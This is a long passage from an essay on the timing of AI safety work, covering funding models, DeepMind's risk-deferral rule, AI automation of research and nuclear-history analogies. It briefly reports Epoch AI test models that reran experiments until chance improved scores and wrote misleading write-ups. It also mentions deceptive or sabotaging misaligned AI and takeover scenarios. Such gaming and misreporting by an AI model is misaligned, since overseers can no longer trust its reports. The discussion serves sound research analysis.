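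So Ord agreed with Hanson about most technical research but not about building a field early. Russell's redesign is harder to classify. He could call it course setting, since he thinks the whole discipline is going the wrong way. But changing course early helps only people who know the better direction, and nearsightedness affects that knowledge as much as anything else.

Ord guessed the figure of a tenth and gave no data for it. He combined it with a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, featured the essay again and asked readers whether the field had divided its effort well since. One reader thought people had repeatedly drained talent and energy out of good sources of growth,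 but the forum had no measurements to check that impression.

Ord returned to the question in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. His median date for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if misaligned is 2038. That is close to the old survey's 2040, but 12 years away instead of 26. He gives the median little weight because his 80 per cent range runs from 3 years to 100.

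Ord argues that waiting for the uncertainty to clear is a mistake, because it probably won't clear until the events are upon us, when only hasty and blunt responses will be possible. Hanson expects people to know far more a decade beforehand, and neither view can be checked yet. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, since people would be least prepared for it. He suspects that specialists in AI risk already do this and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

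Ord also defends slow projects such as founding a field, training students and doing foundational research. His example is AI governance, which hardly existed when Allan Dafoe set out to build it about ten years earlier but now employs hundreds of people. He adds that plans for a late arrival should depend less on the details of current technology, because nine years before he wrote there were no large language models. When the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him in August 2026, Ord's median arrival date was still 2038, and he could not rule out arrival in nine months.

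The 2014 advice was to build general capacity first and do direct work afterwards. By 2026 Ord wanted both at once, because nobody could tell which stage the world had reached. The small example gives this change some support. Suppose a funder thinks the distant machine and the near machine are equally likely. If the funder must either spend everything now or save it all, saving is still better, because it is worth 1.08 on average and early work only 0.3. But with square-root returns, the best plan is to spend about 12 per cent now. The case for hedging therefore depends on both diminishing returns and uncertainty about dates.

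### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how fast to spend money on reducing AI risk. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. They imagine a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers, and saves the rest.

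The stock of money M changes each year by

M′ = rM − s − u

where r is the rate of return, s is spending on research and u is spending on influence. The stock of research R follows

R′ = s^η × R^α + λR

The first term is new research. Cook and Corlouer set α at zero, so existing research makes new research neither easier nor harder. They set η at 0.3, so doubling the budget raises a year's output by only 23 per cent. Spending ten years' money in a single year would produce about twice an ordinary year's output, while spending it steadily would produce ten years' worth. Anyone who accepts 0.3 therefore already has a strong reason to begin at once and spread spending out. Hanson's assumption that total resources matter much more than years corresponds to an η near 1.

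The second term, λR, stands for research losing value as paradigms change. They set λ at −0.03, a loss of about 3 per cent a year. They guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. They then spread the loss over 38 years, although 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, their guess implies a loss of between 4 and 16 per cent a year, so the rate they used is below the whole range. They may have chosen a lower rate because some safety research does not concern language models and could last longer. At 3 per cent a year, 43 per cent of the research of 2022 would still be useful in 2050. This share is the model's counterpart to q, and Hanson would put it far lower.

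Influence works in a similar way but fades faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, until it costs fifty times what it cost in 2015. Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, P, in which each can partly replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(P − P₀)))

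At the bottom of the curve extra preparation achieves little, in the middle it achieves a great deal, and near the top there is little left to gain. The constants k and P₀ set how steep the curve is and where its middle lies. The funder then chooses the spending plan that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t. The discount rate d is 2 per cent a year, to allow for other catastrophes, and it makes a success in 2100 worth 21 per cent of a success now. A computer searches for the best plan, with no guarantee of finding it.

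Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases, combining three median dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty. The table gives the approximate best annual spending between 2022 and 2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 8 | 5 |

They put actual spending at no more than 3 per cent. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021, or at most 2.6 per cent of the money they assumed it had set aside for the purpose. The best plan improves most on steady spending of 4 per cent a year when AGI is near. Its result is 39 per cent better in the medium case with a 2030 median, but less than 2 per cent better in the hard case with a 2050 median, so a funder who expects AGI late loses very little by getting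 the timing wrong. The latest median they tried was 2050, a century before Hanson's.

They also changed inputs one at a time. A higher discount rate, milder diminishing returns and a larger starting fund each raised the best spending rate. Slower growth of the fund lowered the best rate, but it stayed above the actual rate. More surprisingly, the best rate rose both when research was highly serial and when it was easy to do in parallel, and they could not yet explain the serial result. They did not vary the loss of research value by itself, although it is the input closest to Hanson's objection.

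The main results assume that the funder gets no warning before AGI arrives. In a separate test, the funder learns that AGI is six months away and can spend a tenth of the remaining money, which improved the outcome by 36 per cent. A year's warning, with a fifth of the money available, improved it by 56 per cent. Warning also raised the optimal level of early spending, although one might expect it to favour saving.

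The roughly forty inputs are fragile. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". More than half of the $32.3 billion he counted as the wider movement's money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Cook had used that total to estimate that the money was growing by about 20 per cent a year. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the same calculation gives roughly 6 per cent, close to the most pessimistic rate tested.

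A critic who checked the equations found a worse problem. Cook and Corlouer gave research spending an exponent of 0.3 before an alarm and 0.05 after it. Because these differ, the comparison depends on the unit of money. If the calculation is in millions, spending $100 million yields 4.0 units of research before the alarm and 1.3 after it. In billions, it yields 0.5 before and 0.9 after, which reverses the order. Cook replied that the error does not affect the main results because they include no spending after an alarm. It does cast doubt on the figures of 36 and 56 per cent. The critic also objected to the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the money has to consider how other funders will react, and the best plan may then be quite different.

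In November 2022 Cook added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random, to find plans that do well across many possible worlds. In a small number of runs, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. This is the most useful figure in the work because it doesn't depend on one set of guesses, and it is much closer to actual spending than the headline range.

Cook and Corlouer's second model separates capacity that grows, such as people, skills and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median date for AGI's arrival is 2040 or 2050, the best plan in this model is to use no more than about 3 per cent of capacity a year on direct work and save most of it for the years around AGI's arrival. This is very close to Ord's 2014 advice. The heavy use of resources in the main model can include training researchers, so the two results are compatible, but neither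 supports committing early to one technical remedy.

### DeepMind's rule for deferring risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind decides which AI dangers its staff will work on now. For most new technology, the paper recommends releasing it in stages, watching for harm and fixing problems as they appear. This approach is inadequate for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. But precautions against such harms have to be based on limited evidence, and may turn out to be unnecessary or unworkable. The paper calls this the evidence dilemma, which is similar to Collingridge's dilemma.

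Under one rule, researchers should work on a severe risk now if people can foresee how AI could gain the abilities that the risk requires. If the risk depends on improvements that people cannot yet foresee, researchers should wait for more evidence, which may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better defence.

Shah and colleagues treat deception by a capable model as a risk to work on now, along with the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research by doing what human researchers do. They defer the risks of a system that directly edits its own internal values, and most of the new dangers that superintelligence might bring. They also defer the risk that a system's goals drift because it learns very novel concepts while running. Learning of that kind looked too weak in 2025 to work on this risk yet, but they want people to keep measuring it in case that changes.

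Postponing work on a risk is safe only if the risk can be detected before it arrives. Shah and colleagues therefore assume approximate continuity, meaning that general abilities rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. They allow for some jumps, provided these are not too large, too frequent or too general. As evidence, they cite a search through the history of technology that found large discontinuities to be rare, and several studies of language models. One team predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another study predicted results on broad tests over a tenfold increase in computing power, but its errors of up to 20 points are large for deciding whether work on a risk can wait.

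The assumption is about how progress relates to research inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, several years' worth of progress could arrive in months without a discontinuity. Georgetown University researchers concluded in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* that people may be unable either to detect such an acceleration in advance or to rule it out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported for the evaluation group METR that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. DeepMind's rule depends on such measurements, which are getting worse when they are most needed.

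Shah and colleagues also assume that AI developers will keep using very large-scale learning and search, and they argue this for about the next five years. They accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if another approach replaced it. They also mention Drexler's idea of many interacting components. If dangerous abilities came from the combination, blocking access to any one component would not help, because someone could rebuild it.

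This is a fairly Hansonian position, held by people who think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They work on a design they can see and leave more speculative machines for later. They think it worthwhile for someone to fund slower bets, such as mathematical theories of agents, but not as a company's main safety work.

### AI labour as a reason to wait

If AI systems can do alignment research, saving money for later could gain a donor far more than interest, because money saved today might pay for thousands of artificial researchers. That would also weaken Dai's objection that a donor can store money but not talent. Ord allowed for something similar in 2014, when he listed better tools among the reasons later research might be easier.

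By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) included an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how staff did them and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Claude is a poor judge of its own contribution, but an error in the rating scale would have to grow very quickly to produce a rise that large in six months.

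A model that can lead a research task may still be unable to come up with the idea behind it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score and wrote up the results misleadingly, and people had to check everything. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper describing the human method still failed to match it.

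That was one task, and the ability is improving. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next in 51 per cent of difficult cases in November 2025 and in 64 per cent by April 2026. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A funder in December 2026 could reasonably expect a saved dollar to buy much more research in a few years, but could not yet hand the research over to AI.

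AI labour that makes later research more productive does not necessarily make waiting better, because it also brings the danger closer. Shah and colleagues expected it to speed up safety and capability research at similar rates for the foreseeable future, since both consist largely of writing code, building datasets and running experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking such automation, lists the balance between the two as an open question. In the small example, waiting is better for the near machine once a saved unit yields more than 1.67 units of later work. But if faster progress also cuts the chance of having enough time from 0.3 to 0.1, a saved unit must yield more than five.

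The speed-up may be smaller than the labour figures suggest, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labour would have to become about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress. AI labour would help alignment more if alignment needs fewer large experiments than capability research does, and less if alignment depends on slow human judgement about whether a result can be trusted.

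Some work cannot wait until AI systems can do it. Shah and colleagues note that a misaligned system could sabotage the safety research it does, and that new research is hard to verify. Their long-term plan is for aligned systems to help align their successors, so people must align the first ones. People also need methods for checking an AI system's research before they rely on it. The misleading write-ups in Epoch's test took human reviewers a lot of effort to deal with, even though the models that wrote them may only have been confused.

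People may also be able to delay the arrival date, which Cook and Corlouer treat as beyond the funder's control. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from capability research to customers and safety. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to agree on something more lasting.

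In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a similar choice, in which a regulator decides whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In his baseline, taking it from customers and using it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. He also finds that committing a fixed share before anyone knows the safety technology has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. This is a reason to set resources aside before a design exists. It does not support choosing the remedy in advance, because a share of computing power can go to whichever method turns out to work.

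### What the models can and cannot settle

Hanson could use Cook and Corlouer's equations without changing his mind. He would set η near 1, assume that old research loses its value quickly, and move the median to 2150, which would remove most of the reason for early spending. The equations are useful because they break a general dispute about whether it is too early into disagreements about separate numbers, some of which people can investigate.

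The numbers these models need cannot come from the models themselves. The most important one for this dispute is the share of early research that keeps its value after a change of architecture. The available estimates are Ord's guess of less than a tenth and Cook and Corlouer's guess of 1 to 30 per cent. A better estimate has to come from the record of which early research kept its value.

None of these models covers Russell's largest request, which is to rebuild every branch of AI without fixed objectives. They measure research in money or computing power, and a funder who regrets a research budget can cut it the following year. The redesign would be hard to undo, and most of the burden would fall on people outside safety research. Option value is therefore a stronger objection to the redesign than to the research that might one day justify it. But companies are building more products on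 the present designs every year, so the decision to keep those designs is also getting harder to reverse.

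## Nuclear weapons and other historical cases of early warning

Hanson compares preparing early for advanced AI to warning people in 1500 about nuclear weapons. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that such a warning would have come "way too early to do much useful", and that the best response would have been to collect general resources and wait until people knew much more. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he used the year 1000 instead. In 2023 he went back to 1500 and broadened the comparison, saying that people then could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations, weapons and other technology.

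Hanson's comparison is about timing and doesn't imply that the danger is imaginary, since nuclear weapons did arrive. A warning in 1500 would have been useless because the first bomb was 445 years away and nobody knew that matter contained so much energy, or even what a chemical element was. People usually know less about more distant events, but not always. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, whereas physicists in 1935, ten years before Hiroshima, didn't know about nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers the bomb. A fair test of Hanson's comparison therefore requires examining what people knew at each stage of the history and how they could have used a warning.

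### Atomic energy before fission

In the early 1900s, radioactivity was a recent discovery. Radium gave off heat year after year with no visible change, and Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, concluded that atoms must hold an enormous store of energy. In 1904 he told an audience of British military engineers that whoever learned to release it at will would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. By 1909, according to an essay in UnHerd, he was arguing that this energy could power cities or blow them up. But nobody knew how to make atoms release it any faster. A government that believed Soddy could have funded more research on radioactivity or tried to negotiate a treaty on future weapons, but it could not have designed safeguards for a technology that did not yet exist.

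The novelist H. G. Wells read Soddy and published *The World Set Free* in 1914. Its atomic bombs keep exploding for weeks and would have taught an engineer nothing useful, but Wells was better on politics. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Wells imagined weapons which favoured the attacker so strongly that nations had to form a world government to control them. Wells had no idea how the bomb would work, but thirty-one years before Hiroshima he could already think quite well about how it would affect relations between countries, which nobody could have done in 1500.

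In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the age, said in a lecture that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason, because when experimenters split lithium atoms with protons, so few protons hit their target that the experiment used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the lecture in a newspaper. As he later told the story, he was crossing a road when he realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going. Historians disagree about whether he had the idea within a day of the lecture and how clear it was at first.

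### Szilard's patent

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in 2014 by the researcher Katja Grace, the historian Wellerstein explains that the patent Szilard filed in 1934 depended on an assumption that no experiment supported. Szilard assumed that some nuclear process could begin with one neutron and produce more than one, which would let people release a great deal of energy. He knew of no element in which this reaction would work. He was not thinking of fission, and he mixed the good idea with several bad ones.

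Szilard asked the British government to keep the patent secret, and the Admiralty took it over in 1936. Wellerstein thinks Szilard did not expect a patent to stop the Germans. Szilard hoped that military officials would study it and pay for experiments, but they did not. He planned to bombard many materials with neutrons to see whether any sustained a reaction, starting with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and doubts that anyone had good reason in 1934 to think the idea would work.

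It may have been lucky that nobody gave Szilard the money. The physicist Enrico Fermi had been splitting uranium atoms in Rome since 1934 without realising it. If a well-funded search had revealed this in 1935, several governments would have had four years of peace in which to develop a bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that Szilard was later glad he had not started his search in Britain, because the work might have led to a German bomb before a British or American one. Hanson's comparison leaves out this risk of early work. By 1934 an attempt to prepare could have brought the danger closer, rather than merely wasting effort as it would have in 1500.

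The patent did have one benefit. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years when chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and Wellerstein says this made him better prepared than anyone else to recognise what the discovery meant.

### The secrecy campaign

The news of fission became public in January 1939. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California then all thought of it within about a week. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

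Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. In March 1939 they met with Edward Teller to decide whether to publish, and Fermi gave way because the other two outvoted him. Ord heard the same confusion over the word "conservative" at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers called it conservative to expect no surprising progress and safety researchers called it conservative to expect some.

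Joliot-Curie refused to join them. His team published in March and April, and the second paper reported that each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting about fission and started a project in the war office.

Szilard did better with later results. He persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. It's hard to say how much the secrecy achieved, since Soviet physicists published correct figures for graphite and the Germans seem not to have noticed. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft paper that in effect described a route to plutonium, and asked whether it should stay secret. Szilard asked him to delay it, and he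 did. Turner wrote to him because he was known for worrying about secrecy, so the earlier campaign had some value even though the French had defeated its main purpose.

Grace examined all this in a 72-page case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. People who wanted early work on AI had been citing Szilard as someone who foresaw a danger years ahead and reduced it, and she wanted to know whether that was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her main conclusions. Szilard's predictions were good, but his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. These conclusions are easier to believe because MIRI would have benefited from more flattering ones.

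Grace was also unimpressed by the most famous episode, the letter about uranium bombs that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Popular accounts, including UnHerd's, treat it as the start of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. The letter led to a small advisory committee, but Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb. Wellerstein gives most of the credit to British scientists, whose 1941 report persuaded American officials that a bomb was practical. He doubts that the timetable would have changed much without the letter.

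### Working from a design

The British work began with a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, wrote in early 1940. A French physicist had estimated in 1939 that a critical mass, the amount needed for an explosive chain reaction, would weigh 44 tons, or 13 tons if surrounded by a material that reflected neutrons. Frisch and Peierls considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, and estimated a critical mass of a pound or two. Their estimate was too low, but it made a bomb that an aircraft could carry seem possible.

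They could now think about consequences in detail. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people effectively on a large scale and that the best defence was the threat to reply with a similar bomb, so production should start quickly. The most concrete warning yet became a reason to build the weapon sooner. Even with a design, people could foresee some things much better than others. The British report of 1941 estimated the bomb's power to within a factor of about four of the Hiroshima explosion, but it underestimated the cost of the uranium plant by a factor of more than forty.

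In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would create heat unprecedented on earth, and wondered whether it might ignite the air or the oceans. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, and the group's further calculations convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible. They did this three years before the first test and before anyone had operated a reactor. It is a good example of safety research on a machine that exists only on paper. It also fits Hanson's view that people need a fairly definite design before they can study how it will fail, since Soddy could not have done the calculation in 1909.

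Ord is less sure that the physicists handled the danger well. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb for their own country. In 1954, American scientists with more experience than the 1942 physicists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to a hydrogen bomb, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted. Ord suggests that an independent team should have checked the 1942 calculations, and another should have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead.

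Some dangers of making nuclear weapons appeared only once the factories existed. In the discussion under a 2023 post about Hanson, one participant recalled that the physicist Richard Feynman had prevented an accident by pointing out that plants were storing too much uranium too close together. Nobody needed to solve that problem in 1933, and it would have been hard to foresee then.

### Plans for international control

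Controlling the bomb after the war was a different kind of problem, and people probably took it up too late. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the weapon before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed convinced, but Churchill rejected the idea at once. Ord thinks there was little to lose by trying, since Soviet spies were already sending home American and British secrets. He also thinks Roosevelt made a large mistake earlier in the war by keeping policy away from the scientists, who had done much of the best thinking about it.

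Vannevar Bush, the administrator who had pushed the American project into production, argued for international control during the war and again in September 1945, when he warned President Truman of a secret arms race. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) looks to the plan for lessons about later technologies. It treats the plan as a serious proposal despite its radicalism, and discusses muddled policymaking at length.

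Distrust between the Soviet Union and the United States might have defeated any plan. But the people who made these plans had the technical knowledge they needed and not enough time to persuade governments. A discussion that began in 1939 would have had six more years. It would not have needed a blueprint, because Wells had identified the main political difficulty in 1914.

Different kinds of useful work on the bomb therefore became possible at different times. Political thinking could begin decades ahead and secrecy mattered from 1939, but checks on the device itself had to wait until about 1942. Hanson is right that technical work in 1500 would have achieved nothing, and this was still largely true in 1909. But he also expects people to know a lot more about advanced AI a decade before it arrives. Ten years before Hiroshima, nobody knew about fission, and the bomb destroyed the city six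 years and seven months after fission was publicly announced.

### Which date is like the present?

Russell took a different lesson from this history. In *Human Compatible*, he uses the story of Rutherford and Szilard to show how badly experts can misjudge what is possible, and writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day. He also mentions Szilard when he says that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if only one breakthrough were missing. Hanson quotes that sentence on Overcoming Bias but replaces the mention of Szilard with an ellipsis.

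Russell exaggerates what Szilard had solved. After Szilard had the idea, it took five years for anyone to discover fission, nine to build a reactor and almost twelve to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project employed about half a million people over its life and at its peak used 0.4 per cent of American national income. A technology can take years to build even when the idea behind it comes suddenly. The bomb was also not a jump by every measure. Ord reports that plutonium has about three million times the explosive power of the same weight of TNT, but that one more Nagasaki-type bomb probably still cost more than TNT with the same explosive power.

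The episode does show that a famous expert's dismissal is weak evidence. A writer in UnHerd uses it to argue that AI is now in "a Thirties moment" and that anyone who hears eminent scientists disagree should be uncertain and somewhat frightened. But even someone who was rightly frightened in 1933 could have done very little, and the writer admits to not knowing exactly what to do about AI now, which leaves Hanson's question unanswered.

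Hanson and Russell each chose the date that suits his argument. One way to test their choices is to take the number of years a forecast gave until advanced AI and count back that many years from 1945.

| Forecast | Years remaining | Equivalent date | State of nuclear knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's median of about 2150 | about 130 | about 1815 | Chemists had a new theory of atoms |
| Russell's estimate in 2019 | about 80 | 1865 | Nobody had observed radioactivity |
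| Ord's median in 2026 | 12 | 1933 | Physicists knew of the neutron but not of fission |

On this measure, nobody's estimate in the dispute corresponds to 1500. Hanson's comparison with that year makes AI more than three times as remote as his own median estimate does. Russell's estimate corresponds to 1865 rather than 1933. That was thirty-one years before the discovery of radioactivity, when a warning about atomic bombs would have been nearly as useless as in 1500. Only Ord's more recent forecast corresponds to 1933, Szilard's year.

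Counting years leaves out how much people already know, and by that measure AI in 2019 was much further along than nuclear energy was in 1865, when nobody had deliberately released any. Researchers in 2019 had machines that could learn, plan and win at Go, and could experiment on them every day, but they did not know whether the dangerous machines would work on the same principles. Russell thought several breakthroughs were still missing. By his account, 2019 would be earlier than 1933, when physicists were one idea and one discovery away from a workable reaction. The present could therefore resemble the 1930s in how soon the technology arrives but some other date in how well people understand it.

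### Shapira's reply to the year 1500

The entrepreneur Liron Shapira (2023), in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, accepted part of the comparison. He agreed that control is complicated, that people know very little about how to control advanced AI, and that in this respect they are like people in 1500 planning for the organisations of the twentieth century. He then listed three differences:

- The thing people will need to control is likely to be more intelligent than a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person.
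- If it comes into existence before people are very good at controlling it, humanity will probably die out.
- All this is likely to happen within a decade or two.

Only the last of these, Shapira's date, bears directly on whether it is too early. The other two raise the stakes, but a monk who learned in 1500 that a future weapon could kill everybody would still have had no idea what to do about it. If Shapira is right about the date, the comparison fails, because ten or twenty years before the bomb was 1925 to 1935. The extinction claim matters less directly, because a late start would be tolerable if people could learn from the first disaster, as they did with boilers and aircraft.

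Shapira recognised that Hanson does not believe the three claims, and said he and Hanson were partly talking past each other. Hanson replied in the comments that an AI system's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed its early growth, since it becomes superintelligent only afterwards. Another commenter answered that developers in 2023 had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run when they appeared. Hanson said businesses watch their revenue closely and would soon notice unhappy customers. The commenter did not expect a misaligned superintelligence to cost a company any revenue before it tried to take over. This exchange was more productive than the argument about 1500, because the commenter named something people could build in advance without knowing the final design.

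Ord reaches a similar conclusion about timing from nuclear espionage. Even at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the bomb, important ideas leaked within about two months to two years. A company that planned to develop powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would probably have rivals close behind it, and so almost no time for the safety work. Ord therefore wants safety research done alongside AI research. This is a reason not to leave safety research to the last minute, but it doesn't show that the work should have started eighty years ahead.

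### Recombinant DNA, the internet and jet airliners

People who favour early action often cite the Asilomar conference. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no evidence of harm appeared.

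The biologists acted before anyone had been hurt, and they could easily undo their precautions when the danger looked smaller. That is a success for caution, although nobody can tell whether the rules prevented an accident. But the biologists had already been using the technique for about two years and knew which experiments worried them, so Hanson could accept everything they did.

The internet is a better case for Russell. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that engineers designed many of its early protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, without security in mind, and that the internet is still less secure than it could have been. By the time the threat was obvious, too many machines relied on the old protocols to replace them easily, which is the late half of the Collingridge dilemma. Yet the engineers who could have done better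 were the ones writing the protocols in the 1970s and 1980s, who already had a design to work on. The useful time to act was after the network had been conceived but before millions of people had joined it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. The estimate comes from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a 1984 report by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller for the US Department of Defense. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) says that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions while they develop the concept, define the requirements and choose the architecture.

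This figure is weaker support for an early start than it seems. "Early" here means early in a project to build a particular kind of system, when engineers know roughly what it is for and can compare possible designs, not decades before anyone knows what the machine will be. The figure also counts decisions without measuring how many of them people get right at that stage. It does support involving safety researchers when developers choose an architecture. If developers unknowingly chose the architecture of advanced AI in the 2010s or 2020s, then Russell's timing was better than his eighty-year estimate would suggest.

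Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made Hanson's point with an analogy to aircraft. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that it was as if someone in 1925 had called for urgent work on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He said it would have been difficult to make such jets safe before the turbojet was invented, and that doing so took decades of careful engineering, with no magic recipe. He also said that no aircraft had yet crossed the Atlantic non-stop, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown had done so in 1919.

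The history mostly supports him. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two of them broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal failed, and found that repeated flights had cracked the cabin. Nobody working on the wood and fabric aircraft of 1925 would have planned for that. But some older research still applied, because it concerned how materials fail, which did not depend on the engine. In 1920 A. A. Griffith, of the British government's aircraft establishment, had explained why small cracks make solids break so easily, and later engineers built the theory of crack growth on his work. The airlines could also take the Comet out of service after the crashes, whereas Russell fears a machine that nobody can stop.

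### The limits of the cases

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studied the effects of AI, raised a broader doubt in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), arguing that a technology can change the world enormously without giving people at the start any influence over the result. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well in a way that would still matter today. It is not clear that this man could have done much, and Garfinkel said the same of people who were early to electricity, the wheel and steel. To have such influence, people need leverage, which he defined as finding something that could go well or badly and is foreseeably likely to stay that way far into the future.

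The Englishman's case is a stronger objection to Russell than the year 1500, because the Englishman was not too early. Steam engines were already pumping water out of mines, but nobody could predict which choices would last. Garfinkel was asking about influence over centuries, though, and a person might prevent a catastrophe without having any such influence. He also thought that few things had lasted for hundreds of years in a way people could have predicted, but that record would be a poor guide if AI could do permanent damage. He did not tell people to wait, and he was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance because it had at least some plausible ways to help. He guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing it with the very long term in mind.

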